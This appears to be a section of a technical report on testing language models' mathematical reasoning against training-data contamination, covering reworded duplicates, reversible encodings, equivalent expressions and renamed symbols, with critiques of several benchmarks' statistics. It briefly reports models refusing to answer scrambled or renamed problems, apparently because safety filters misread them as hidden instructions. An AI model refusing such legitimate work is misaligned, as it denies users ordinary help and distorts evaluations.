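On MuSR, accuracy rose by up to 22 points, and by as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. Because the model could not recall the unseen mysteries, it must have learned something about how to solve mysteries of this type. It learned almost nothing from similar texts that were not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. It looks like what this report calls method recall.

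The evidence that the gain was real is stronger than the evidence that it was shallow. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and random guessing gives about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may stay near chance even if its reasoning has improved. The paper acknowledges this and recommends controls on which the model starts well above chance.

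The results differed on the other two benchmarks. Reworded duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and a combination of three kinds of rewording lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark verbatim, so the "unseen" half was not really unseen. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the seen items, as would be expected if the model were recalling particular items. Reworded duplicates added about 7 points on unseen items and almost 12 on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks used as a control. Here the model seems to have improved at programming in general, so duplicates in training data do not always make a score misleading.

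The last experiment used a more realistic dose. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, which gives

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004,

or four duplicates of a given test item in every 10,000 training examples. The team applied this rate to MuSR, for which it had found no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. It took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four reworded duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The rate per mystery was therefore realistic, but duplicates made up 5% of the training set as a whole, and the models went through the set ten times.

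All three models in this experiment, Olmo 3, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, showed the gain of 10 to 11 points mentioned earlier over versions trained on the ordinary examples alone. The Olmo result is the least certain. Halfway through training, Olmo showed no gain on unseen items, and part of the final gap arose because the comparison model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models showed a clear gain by the halfway point. Exact copies helped the Qwen models about as much as reworded ones did, but gave Olmo essentially no gain on unseen items.

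Someone building a mathematics test can use the same search. They would embed the source problems, retrieve at least the 100 closest texts for each from an open corpus, and have a language model and then a mathematician judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. This could find matches like the Quora question about b + 7 and 9b + 7, which a search for the words of the AIME problem would miss.

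In the MuSR results, the models also improved on mysteries that had no duplicates in the added training data, because the data contained duplicates of other mysteries of the same type. So even if a test builder confirms that a corpus contains no reworded equivalent of a problem, the model may still have learned how to solve it from duplicates of other problems in the same benchmark.

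## Rewriting a problem in another notation or encoding

A test builder can make existing problems less familiar by changing only their notation. This takes little work because the answers stay the same and a program can usually do the conversion. However, a model may be able to undo the change and recover the original problem.

### The GHOSTS integrals

Frieder and colleagues took the 100 integrals in GHOSTS from Lample and Charton's *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), which trained a small neural network to integrate functions. Lample and Charton published their data in prefix notation, also called Polish notation, which needs no brackets. For example, 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes `+ 2 * 3 + 5 2`.

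You can convert `+ * 2 x cos x` back to standard notation by reading from the left. The plus sign adds the two terms that follow it. The first is `* 2 x`, which means 2x, and the second is cos x. The function is therefore 2x + cos x, and its antiderivative is x² + sin x, plus a constant. The strings in the published files are slightly longer because every integer has a sign in front of it.

Frieder and colleagues converted the problems by hand, since they could not reach Lample and Charton to ask for a conversion program. They asked ChatGPT questions such as "What is the integral of 12 + 6cosh(x)" and checked the answers with Mathematica and against the published solutions. The January 2023 version averaged 2.51 out of 5, and 70% of its answers got a 2, the rating for an entirely wrong answer. GPT-4 averaged 3.50, exactly the pass mark, but on a subset of only ten integrals, so the margin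 of error is about one point either way. By comparison, Lample and Charton's network had solved 98.4% of 500 integrals at the first attempt, against 84.0% for Mathematica with a 30-second limit, though all these scores are now of historical interest only.

The conversion took the problems out of an unusual encoding and put them into LaTeX, the standard system for typing mathematics and the notation in which models see most integrals. Many of the converted strings may have been new to ChatGPT, but their form was familiar. The function 12 + 6cosh(x) could come from any calculus worksheet, and 2x + cos x almost certainly appears on several.

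ChatGPT's mistakes don't look like problems with notation either. It claimed that

(4 + x)(4 + 3x)e^(x(4 + x)²)

has no elementary antiderivative. But (4 + x)(4 + 3x) is the derivative of the exponent, so the antiderivative is just e^(x(4 + x)²). It made a similar claim about 1/(2 + ln(3/2)), which is a constant, so its integral is that constant times x. In the first case ChatGPT missed a standard method, and in the second it may have reacted to the logarithm without noticing that the expression contains no x.

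### Familiar notation, unfamiliar integrals

Lample and Charton's own tests show that a problem can fall outside a model's training distribution even when it uses the same notation as the training data. They generated integrals in three ways. In forward generation, they used a computer algebra program to integrate random functions. In backward generation, they differentiated a random function, then used the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. The third method used integration by parts to build new integrals from ones already in the collection. They trained networks on different mixtures of the three kinds and tested each network on all three. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of a network's 50 best candidate answers was right.

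| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 17.2% when the network trained on forward integrals was tested on backward ones, even though every problem was in prefix notation. Forward problems average about 19 symbols and their solutions 50, while backward problems average 70 and their solutions 21. Lample and Charton explain that a network trained on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten expressions. Such a network fails on x⁵ sin x, whose antiderivative is long, though a calculus student can find it by repeated integration by parts.

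The scores near 100% may also partly reflect similarity between the test and training problems. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) replaced every constant in the data with a placeholder, ignored plus and minus signs, and looked for test problems that then matched a training problem. About 76% of the by-parts test problems matched, compared with 65% of the forward and 25% of the backward ones. GHOSTS took 59 of its 100 integrals from the by-parts test set, so it is unfair to judge ChatGPT, which had no such preparation, against the network's near-perfect record.

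Even with these near-copies, the network had not fully learned the rules. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) found that it integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴², where the right answer is (88/43)x⁴³. With coefficients between 1 and 100, its first answer to problems of this form was wrong 45.5% of the time. It also integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but failed on their sum.

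A test builder should compare the test items with typical training material in length and structure as well as notation. An independent source of problems also helps. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, point out that the field still has no agreed benchmark for integration, although the RUBI project has a collection of more than 72,000 integrals. They also cite work arguing that prefix notation is rather poorly suited to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because an operator can be far from the terms it acts on. If so, a model could do worse on prefix notation simply because it is harder to process.

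### Thirteen reversible encodings

A stricter design uses encodings that a program can undo exactly, and gives the model instructions for undoing them. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table shows roughly how they change the phrase "Find the smallest positive integer" or, in the last row, a single word.

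| Group | Transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions | Double negations, opposites, wrappers | Find the not not smallest not not positive integer |
| Mixing in a second problem | By line, by word, by symbol | Find How the many smallest primes positive divide integer 111 |
| Reversals | Order of sentences, order of words, letters within words | dniF eht tsellams evitisop regetni |
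| Grids | Rail fence, rectangle perimeter, horizontal snake, vertical snake | "intersection" becomes the rows isen, nrco, teti |

In the last example, a vertical snake, the text runs down the first column, up the second, down the third and up the fourth. In a horizontal snake, the rows run alternately left to right and right to left. A rail fence places the letters in a zigzag across several rows and fills the gaps with dots. The perimeter version writes the text clockwise around a rectangle. Two of the word substitutions, opposites and wrappers, are closer to renaming and to redefining operators than to changing the encoding.

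Golikov and colleagues set themselves several design rules:

- The transformation must not add or remove any mathematical information.
- A program must be able to restore the original text exactly, which they checked with a reversal script for each rule.
- A person with pen and paper must be able to decode the text.
- The prompt must state the rule in plain English and tell the model to restore the problem first and then solve it. (Double negations came without an explanation, and the other two word substitutions had their definitions inside the problem.)
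- In a grid, dots or padding must keep the rows and columns aligned.

They also cleaned the text before transforming it. This matters because reversing LaTeX code can produce a backslash followed by b, which some software reads as a backspace, deleting the previous character. They applied the same cleaning to the untransformed problems, so it cannot explain a difference between the two versions.

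Golikov and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of accuracy over the 13 transformations and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so test builders should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

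The averages also combine very different results. All the models did fairly well on the word substitutions, but Qwen3 scored zero on rail fences and on problems mixed symbol by symbol. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. An average over 13 encodings depends heavily on how many hard ones it includes, so the results for each encoding are more informative.

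### Tokens and the token limit

One reason for these failures is that models receive text as tokens rather than letters. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to choose tokens, starts from small units and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. A common word such as "smallest" usually ends up as one or two tokens, but the reversed word "tsellams" is rare, so it breaks into several fragments unrelated to size. To reverse it, the model needs to know which letters each fragment contains, which it can only have learned indirectly.

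Golikov and colleagues attribute the scores of zero to this. Their explanation is plausible, but the grids create a second difficulty. Every other row of a horizontal snake reads normally, but in a vertical snake hardly any neighbouring letters of the text are next to each other in a row. The model therefore has to track positions over the whole grid, and could fail at this even if it identified every letter correctly.

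The other cause is the output limit. Each model could write at most about 32,000 tokens for both the decoding and the solution, and answers that reached the limit counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none right. An average so close to the limit suggests that many answers were cut off, although Golikov and colleagues describe the outputs as unproductive loops, which a higher limit would not have fixed. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, with 1% accuracy, so most of those failures probably had another cause. A test builder can check how much the limit matters by reporting how many answers hit it and rerunning those with a higher one.

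### Recall after decoding

The most serious objection to reversible encodings is that a model can decode the text, recover the original problem word for word, and recall the answer as easily as if nobody had encoded it. For example, a model that decodes "dniF eht tsellams evitisop regetni" and the rest of the relatively-prime problem can give the memorized answer, 23.

A small calculation shows how little the score then reveals. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original problems and d the share of encoded problems that it decodes correctly. If decoding has no other effect, and lucky guesses are rare, its accuracy on the encoded problems is about

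d × a.

Suppose two models both score 90% on the original problems, one by recalling every answer and the other by working every answer out. If each decodes 80% of the problems, each scores 72% on the encoded version. The 18-point drop measures only decoding in both cases.

High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out recall, and low accuracy may only mean that the model failed to decode the problem. This matters for Golikov and colleagues' results because their source problems are well known. Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than its difficulty would suggest, and all three closed models in the encoding study came out after both exams. GPT-5.4's drop of 3% shows that it can follow a decoding rule accurately and still finish the problem, but not how it solves AIME problems.

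Recall could even make the drop smaller. Golikov and colleagues cite earlier work by McCoy and colleagues, who tested decoding on its own and found that performance depends heavily on how probable the text is. A memorised problem is very probable text for the model, so the model may fill in parts it failed to decode. It may also recognise the problem from a fragment, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently did with many truncated MATH-500 problems. So a contaminated model might look more robust than a clean one that reasons equally well.

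### A decode-only control

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. To support that conclusion they would need to know how often the models decoded the problems correctly, and they did not test decoding separately. A test builder can do so by giving the same model four tasks:

1. Solve the original problem.
2. Decode the encoded problem and write out the result, without solving it.
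3. Decode the encoded problem and solve it in one answer.
4. In a new conversation, solve the text that the model itself produced in the second task.

A program can compare the decoded text with the original, but someone has to decide which differences matter, because a lost comma is usually harmless while a wrong digit can change the answer.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the original problems and correctly decodes 70% of the encoded ones. The formula predicts a score of 63% (0.9 × 0.7) on the combined task. If the model scores about that, failed decoding explains the whole drop from 90%. If it scores 40%, failed decoding doesn't explain the other 23 points, and the fourth task helps narrow down the cause. If the model does well on that task, the decoded text was good enough, and the model had trouble decoding and solving in one answer.

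Pages of failed decoding attempts might well interfere with the solution that follows, as another experiment by Golikov and colleagues suggests. They gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in a single prompt, in ordinary notation and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and scored only the last one. All five open models did worse than when they got that problem alone. The team examined three of the models internally and measured their attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. In the middle and later layers, 10% to 16.5% of it still went to the irrelevant problems. This doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors. The comparison is also imperfect, because a decoded problem is relevant to the solution that follows it, unlike the unrelated problems in the experiment.

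The control should compare results problem by problem, with several attempts at each, since a model may decode a text correctly once and fail the next time. The problems a model decodes reliably are also likely to be shorter, so the control should compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on their original versions. These checks rule out decoding errors as the explanation for a low score, but they don't detect recall.

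### Equivalent expressions

Another way to rewrite a problem is to make the mathematics look more complicated without changing its value. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, built 35,368 symbolic problems from 100 source problems, some of them from GHOSTS. In more than half of the variants they inserted expressions equal to 1. One source problem asks for the limit of

(2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²)

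as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). An easy variant multiplies the exponent by sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx). That sum is always 1, so the answer is still e^(1/4). Other variants insert extra symbols or numbers that usually change the answer.

Average accuracy over all models was 74.6% on the source problems and 46.8% on the whole benchmark. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models working without code, and of SymPy, a conventional computer algebra program.

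| System | Source problems | Extra symbols | Expressions equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 9.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 21.9 |

Shalyt and colleagues take the lower scores to suggest that models rely on memorised patterns, but SymPy's result in the last row is a good reason for caution. SymPy follows fixed rules and has no training data, yet its score fell from 100% to 21.9% when the problems contained expressions equal to 1. The perfect starting score is partly an artefact, because the team used computer algebra to check the source problems when choosing them. Still, the fall shows that these variants are harder to process even for a system that has memorised nothing.

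The team ran a useful counterpart to a decode-only control by confirming that the models could simplify each inserted expression when it appeared alone, so ignorance of the identities does not explain the failures. A model might still lose track when it has to simplify several of them inside one long formula. Length does not fully explain the failures either, because inserting factors of 1, written as the digit, lengthened some problems by only 3% to 4% but cut some models' accuracy by half or more.

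Shalyt and colleagues also tested how much a known answer would help by putting the source problem and its solution in the prompt. On the variants with factors of 1, accuracy rose by 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27% for GPT-4o and 43.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super. On a group of harder variants, it rose by only 2%, 5.1% and 6.8%. They conclude that contamination would not distort the harder results much. However, the harder variants had new numbers or symbols, so the old answer was usually wrong. The large gains came on the variants with factors of 1, which keep the original answer, as every reversible encoding does. The experiment therefore also supports the objection that a model could decode a problem and then recall its answer.

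One model tested on the benchmark, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, was specially trained to write proofs in the formal language Lean. It scored 46.3% on the whole benchmark, against 45.4% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on. Skill with mathematics in one notation evidently does not always carry over to another, so a low score on problems in an unfamiliar formal language might reflect lack of practice with that language.

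### Other number bases and number words

Rewriting an arithmetic problem in another number base also changes how the answer is written. In base 7, the digits run from 0 to 6 and each place is worth seven times the place to its right. The sum 26 + 34 = 60 becomes 35 + 46 = 114, because 60 is 49 + 7 + 4. A model that ignores the base and adds 35 and 46 in the usual way gets 81, which is not a base-7 number. The test therefore detects a model that recalls the familiar sum, but not one that converts the numbers to base 10, recalls or calculates the sum there and converts it back.

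Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. For example, a model that can do only half of the problems, but always gets those right, scores 50% on every attempt. A model that knows the procedure but slips half of the time on each problem also scores 50% on the first attempt, but it will solve almost all of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Repeated attempts would also help show whether a model that fails on encoded problems decodes them unreliably or cannot decode them at all.

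An unusual base may also be less unusual for a model than for a person. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) compares number puzzles that differ only in the base behind their unknown symbols. It notes that models have far broader memorised knowledge than the average person because their training data cover so much of the internet. A puzzle based on the number system of a little-known language might therefore be new to almost every human solver but not to the model.

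Researchers can also examine the internal workings of open models. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses 2,000 additions and subtractions, each written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, so that "44 + 22 =" also appears as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The study tested 13 models on these problems, with one worked example in the same format to show the expected kind of answer. As the title indicates, shared circuits (groups of internal components that do a particular job) predict whether a model's ability in one format carries over to another. This could help explain why a model fails in one notation and succeeds in another. Shared circuits alone would not show whether the model calculates or recalls an answer, since two formats could also share the components that retrieve a stored sum.

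## Renaming symbols and terms

Renaming changes the names of a problem's variables or technical terms but not the mathematics or the answer. Unlike a cipher or a reversal, it keeps the text readable, so the model only has to keep track of what each new name stands for. If the model's score falls, it may have been relying on familiar names, but strange names may also be harder to work with. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) found that renaming can lower a model's score even on tasks the model never saw in training.

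### Which symbols may change

*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) defines renaming in a way that a program can apply. It divides symbols into interchangeable ones, which only mark a place, and ones with a fixed meaning. A renaming is a one-to-one map that changes only the interchangeable symbols. For example, the function that takes x to x + 1 is the same as the one that takes y to y + 1, but the 1 and the plus sign must stay.

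In a typical problem, the variables and any parameters introduced in the statement, such as a given area S, can be renamed. Constants such as π and e keep their usual symbols because their meaning comes from outside the problem. If k replaced π without explanation, a solver would not know the value of k.

Keeping the symbol π but giving it a new value tests whether a model can override a convention, which is a different skill from following a new name. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes a prompt that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. In more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than guessing.

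Most errors in renaming are mechanical:

- Two names may collide. Renaming r to h turns the volume πr²h into πh³, so a new name must not already occur in the problem. It should also avoid letters with a standard meaning, such as e, i and the d in dx.
- Replacing names one after another can merge them. To swap x and y in x + 2y, a program that first changes x to y gets y + 2y, and then x + 2x. It should replace all the old names at once, or use temporary placeholders.
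- A short name can occur inside a longer one. The program should replace r₀ before r.
- A variable can look like an ordinary word. In one set of renamed solutions, a program changed the parameter a to "coefalpha" and produced the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point". Bisharat and colleagues give a similar example, in which blind replacement turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm".

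The builder then has to apply the same map to the reference solution and to the labels in any diagram. A program can check the result by reversing the map, as with an encoding. Formal languages allow a stronger check. Bisharat and colleagues worked with descriptions of computer systems. They ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, on each renamed description to confirm that it still had the required properties.

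### Replacing a technical term

A technical term can change too, if the problem defines the replacement. With an invented word for "relatively prime", the running example becomes:

"Call two positive integers trelvish if no integer above 1 divides both. What is the smallest integer above 1 that is trelvish to the product of the first 20 positive integers?"

When a test item renames a term, an invented word is safer than a familiar one with a new meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked three models questions whose answers depended on a special definition, with and without that definition. Without it, familiar words that the source had redefined caused the most errors, and models often repeated the same wrong answer. This evidence is indirect because a test item would include the definition, but if a model loses track of it, an invented word such as "trelvish"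 has no usual meaning to fall back on.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about invented things, generates made-up words in bulk. Its generator uses statistics from real text to pick each letter based on the letters before it, and can choose an ending that makes the word look like a noun or an adjective. A filter then removes real English words and any words with repeated characters or unpronounceable strings of consonants.

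The definition of a renamed term needs the most care. Suppose a problem renames "coprime" and asks for the smallest integer that is coprime to 20! and greater than 1. If the builder wrongly defined the new term as "neither number divides the other", 4 and 6 would qualify even though both are even. The answer would still be 23, because every integer from 2 to 22 divides 20! and 23 does not. Comparing only the answers would therefore miss the mistake. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the new definition with the standard one, including edge cases such as whether 1 counts.

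Işık and Li also describe a measure of how consistent a model is under renaming. The tester gives the model n renamed versions of a problem, reverses the renaming in each answer and counts the number u of different answers that remain. The score is

1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1).

A model that gives two different answers across five versions of a problem scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores a perfect 1, so the measure has to be reported alongside accuracy. It also needs a baseline, because a model may give two different answers to the same unchanged problem.

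### PutnamGAP

The largest renaming experiment in competition mathematics is PutnamGAP, from *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025). It uses all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. Each problem has four renamed versions and one rewritten version, for a total of 6,306 items including the originals.

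Hao and colleagues took most of the older problems from scanned books and argue that ordinary web data did not contain accurate digital copies of most of the collection. This claim seems doubtful because they also mention that an earlier public dataset, PutnamBench, covers 640 of the problems and includes their English statements.

OpenAI's model o3 proposed the new names, and a program rejected any that collided with a name already in the problem. One of the problems, from 1938, concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as high as the cylinder. For a given surface area, which shape has the greatest volume? With radius r and height h, the solution maximises

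V = (5/3)πr²h

while keeping the surface area S = 2πrh + 2πr√(h² + r²) fixed, and finds h/r = 2√5/5, or about 0.89. The four renamings are:

| Kind of name | V | r | h | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude | surfacearea |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument | daybreak | landscape |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue | corevolume |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | asdfghjk |

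The misleading names are a nasty touch, since "surfacearea" now stands for the volume.

The buoy is an odd choice of illustration, however, because the question contains no symbols. V, r, h and S appear only in the solution, which the model never sees. In the published record, all four renamed versions have the same question text as the original. If a model solves the original buoy problem and misses a "renamed" one, the names cannot have confused it. Either its answers vary from one attempt to the next, or the strange names in the reference solution confused the grader. Any other problem stated entirely in words would have the same defect.

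The fifth version, which Hao and colleagues call a kernel variant, changes the setting and the answer but is meant to keep the plan of the proof. The new buoy has one cone, half as high as the cylinder, and the painted surface includes the flat bottom. The plan still has five steps: express the surface and volume in r and h, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and work out the best ratio. The ratio k = h/r is now the solution of

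15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0,

which is about 1.552. The plan is the same, but the algebra is clearly worse.

### Results for 18 models

Each model attempted each item once. A language model graded proofs strictly and calculations more leniently. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Rewritten |
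|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 | 28.2 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

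Renaming made little difference. The median loss over the 18 models was about one point with descriptive names and about three points with each of the other kinds of name, and four models did slightly better with descriptive names than with the original ones. Rewriting lowered scores much more. Hao and colleagues report a median loss of 10.3 points, although the median calculated from their published scores for individual models is about 12.

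Some models wrote very little when the names were strange. Claude Opus 4 solved some problems in their original form but missed them when the names were misleading. In 63% of these cases, its new answer was under 200 characters or less than a quarter as long as its original solution. For Grok 4 with unrelated names, the figure was 35%. These models may have given up or refused to answer.

The losses may not be this small for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model tested on a sample of 100 problems, lost 11.8 points with garbled names but only 3.5 with descriptive ones. On 159 of the harder MATH problems, GPT-4.1-nano lost 21.4 points with garbled names.

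### The capability-loss rate

Hao and colleagues also report a figure that makes renaming look far more damaging. Their capability-loss rate is

L = b/(b + s),

where b is the number of problems that a model solves in the original but misses in the variant, and s is the number that it solves in both. The median was 40% for renaming and 70% for rewriting. Taken literally, the first figure means that new names cost a typical model two fifths of what it could do.

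But the rate counts only cases where a model solved the original problem and missed the renamed variant. With descriptive names, which are meant to help, the rate over all models together was still 30%, while the median score fell by only about one point. Models must therefore also have solved nearly as many variants whose originals they had missed.

Ordinary variation between attempts could produce all of this. Suppose a model solves each problem within its reach on 70% of attempts, whatever the names. Of the problems it solves the first time, it will miss 30% the second time, so its capability-loss rate is 30% even though renaming has no effect. The team's data suggest the variation is large. When four models retried the renamed problems they had missed, with no help, they solved 23% to 27% of them.

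One remedy is to run the original problems twice and compute the same rate between the two runs. Only the excess over that baseline could be due to renaming. Another is to report changes in both directions, as *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for theorem provers, does. Most of the models it tested solved the original and missed an equivalent version more often than the reverse, although the counts were small.

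Of 76 problems with usable results for both versions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 43 in their original form and missed 24 of those when they were rewritten, a capability-loss rate of 56%. That rate leaves out six problems that it solved only as rewrites. Counting those, the net loss was 18 problems, or 23.7 points, which is still large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted all the sampled originals and rewrites three times and scored 19.5 to 26.4 points lower on the rewrites each time.

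### Are the rewrites fair?

Models do worse on rewritten problems, but Hao and colleagues go further and conclude that current models' main weakness is carrying a proof plan into a new setting. One of their examples fits this conclusion well. The original problem is to find the length of the curve y² = x³ between two points, and o3 correctly integrated along the curve. When the equation was changed to y⁴ = 16x⁶, o3 found the right endpoints but gave the straight-line distance between them.

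Another possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the rewrites are harder. The team gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash both versions of every problem, in random order and without saying which was the original. It rated 537 pairs equally difficult, 487 rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. The worst kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the same problems. The average loss from rewriting was about 10 points over all pairs, so it must have been roughly 17 on the rest. Most of the loss therefore comes from the pairs not rated equally difficult, and in nearly all of those the rewrite was rated harder.

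Another of the printed examples has a more basic flaw. The original defines three series,

u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …,
v = x + x⁴/4! + x⁷/7! + …,
w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + x⁸/8! + …,

and asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the expression then equals 8. It does at x = 0, but at x = 1 it is about 8.008, so the statement is false. The paper lists o3's attempt to prove it among the failures and blames a change of plan, among other errors. No plan could have worked.

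Each rewrite had to be accepted unanimously by five judges, all copies of o3, in two consecutive rounds. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed rewrite would pass with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, assuming that each judge wrongly accepts a flawed problem 4% of the time and that the judges err independently. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The 4% is also poorly founded, because it comes from one wrong decision among 25 rejections, which cannot be used to estimate how often a judge wrongly accepts.

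A human check of a tenth of the rewrites found no serious errors, so most of them may well be sound. Anyone who rewrites problems automatically should still at least test each new statement numerically, which would have taken a minute in this case.

### Supplying the start of a solution

The team also investigated why models fail on variants of problems they have solved. For each of four models and each kind of variant, they collected up to 30 such failures and asked the model again in three ways: with no help, with the start of an expert solution, and with the start of the model's own correct solution to the original, with the names changed to match. They cut each solution off at about its first equation and removed anything that gave away the answer. The table shows the percentage of failed problems that the models then solved.

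| Kind of variant | No help | Start of expert solution | Start of own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Unrelated names | 22.8 | 41.3 | 30.7 |
| Misleading names | 24.8 | 37.6 | 30.1 |
| Garbled names | 23.6 | 35.3 | 22.7 |
| Rewritten | 15.8 | 23.3 | Not applicable |

The expert's opening helped with renamed problems. In 90 cases a model succeeded only with it, and in 28 cases only without it. The model's own opening made no clear difference. For rewritten problems the counts were 15 and 6, which is not a statistically significant difference. Hao and colleagues conclude that failures under renaming are repairable in a way that failures under rewriting are not.

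This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The ratio of successes to reversals is similar for renaming (3.2) and rewriting (2.5). The rewriting result isn't statistically significant largely because it comes from 21 cases instead of 118. The experiment also lacks a control with the original names. A good first step helps with almost any hard problem, so the gain doesn't show that the new names caused the difficulty. If they had, the model's own opening, translated into the new names, should have helped more than it did.

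### The Obfuscated Natural Number Game

Formal proofs remove some of these difficulties, because a computer checks both the renaming and the answer. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, changed the names in the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players prove facts about whole numbers in Lean. The game starts from the Peano axioms, which define the numbers using zero and a "next number" operation, and develops addition, multiplication and powers in 68 theorems. Each prompt contained the definitions, the theorems proved so far and the permitted proof commands, so a model needed no other information.

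Li scrambled the names of definitions, operations, axioms and theorems to different degrees. At noise level λ, a program replaced each character with probability

P = λ^2.5,

and also inserted and deleted some characters. At λ = 0.4 it replaced about 10% of the characters, and at λ = 1 all of them. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each of six levels, including λ = 0, the original game.

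GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy when the names changed. The three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, showed no statistically significant change in accuracy. This does not establish that renaming had no effect on them, particularly on GPT-5, whose p-value was 0.086 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Partly scrambled names sometimes reduced accuracy more than fully random ones, perhaps because half-readable names are distracting.

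All five models took significantly longer on the renamed versions. Li suggests that they had to search more or rebuild the context without the help of names. That may be so, but random strings also use more tokens, so the same proof takes longer to write. The number of reasoning steps would be a better measure than seconds.

The main limitation, which Li acknowledges, is that the structure is still that of the whole numbers. Addition has two defining rules: a + 0 = a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. With random names these might become

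zK(a, Wq) = a,
zK(a, pT(b)) = pT(zK(a, b)).

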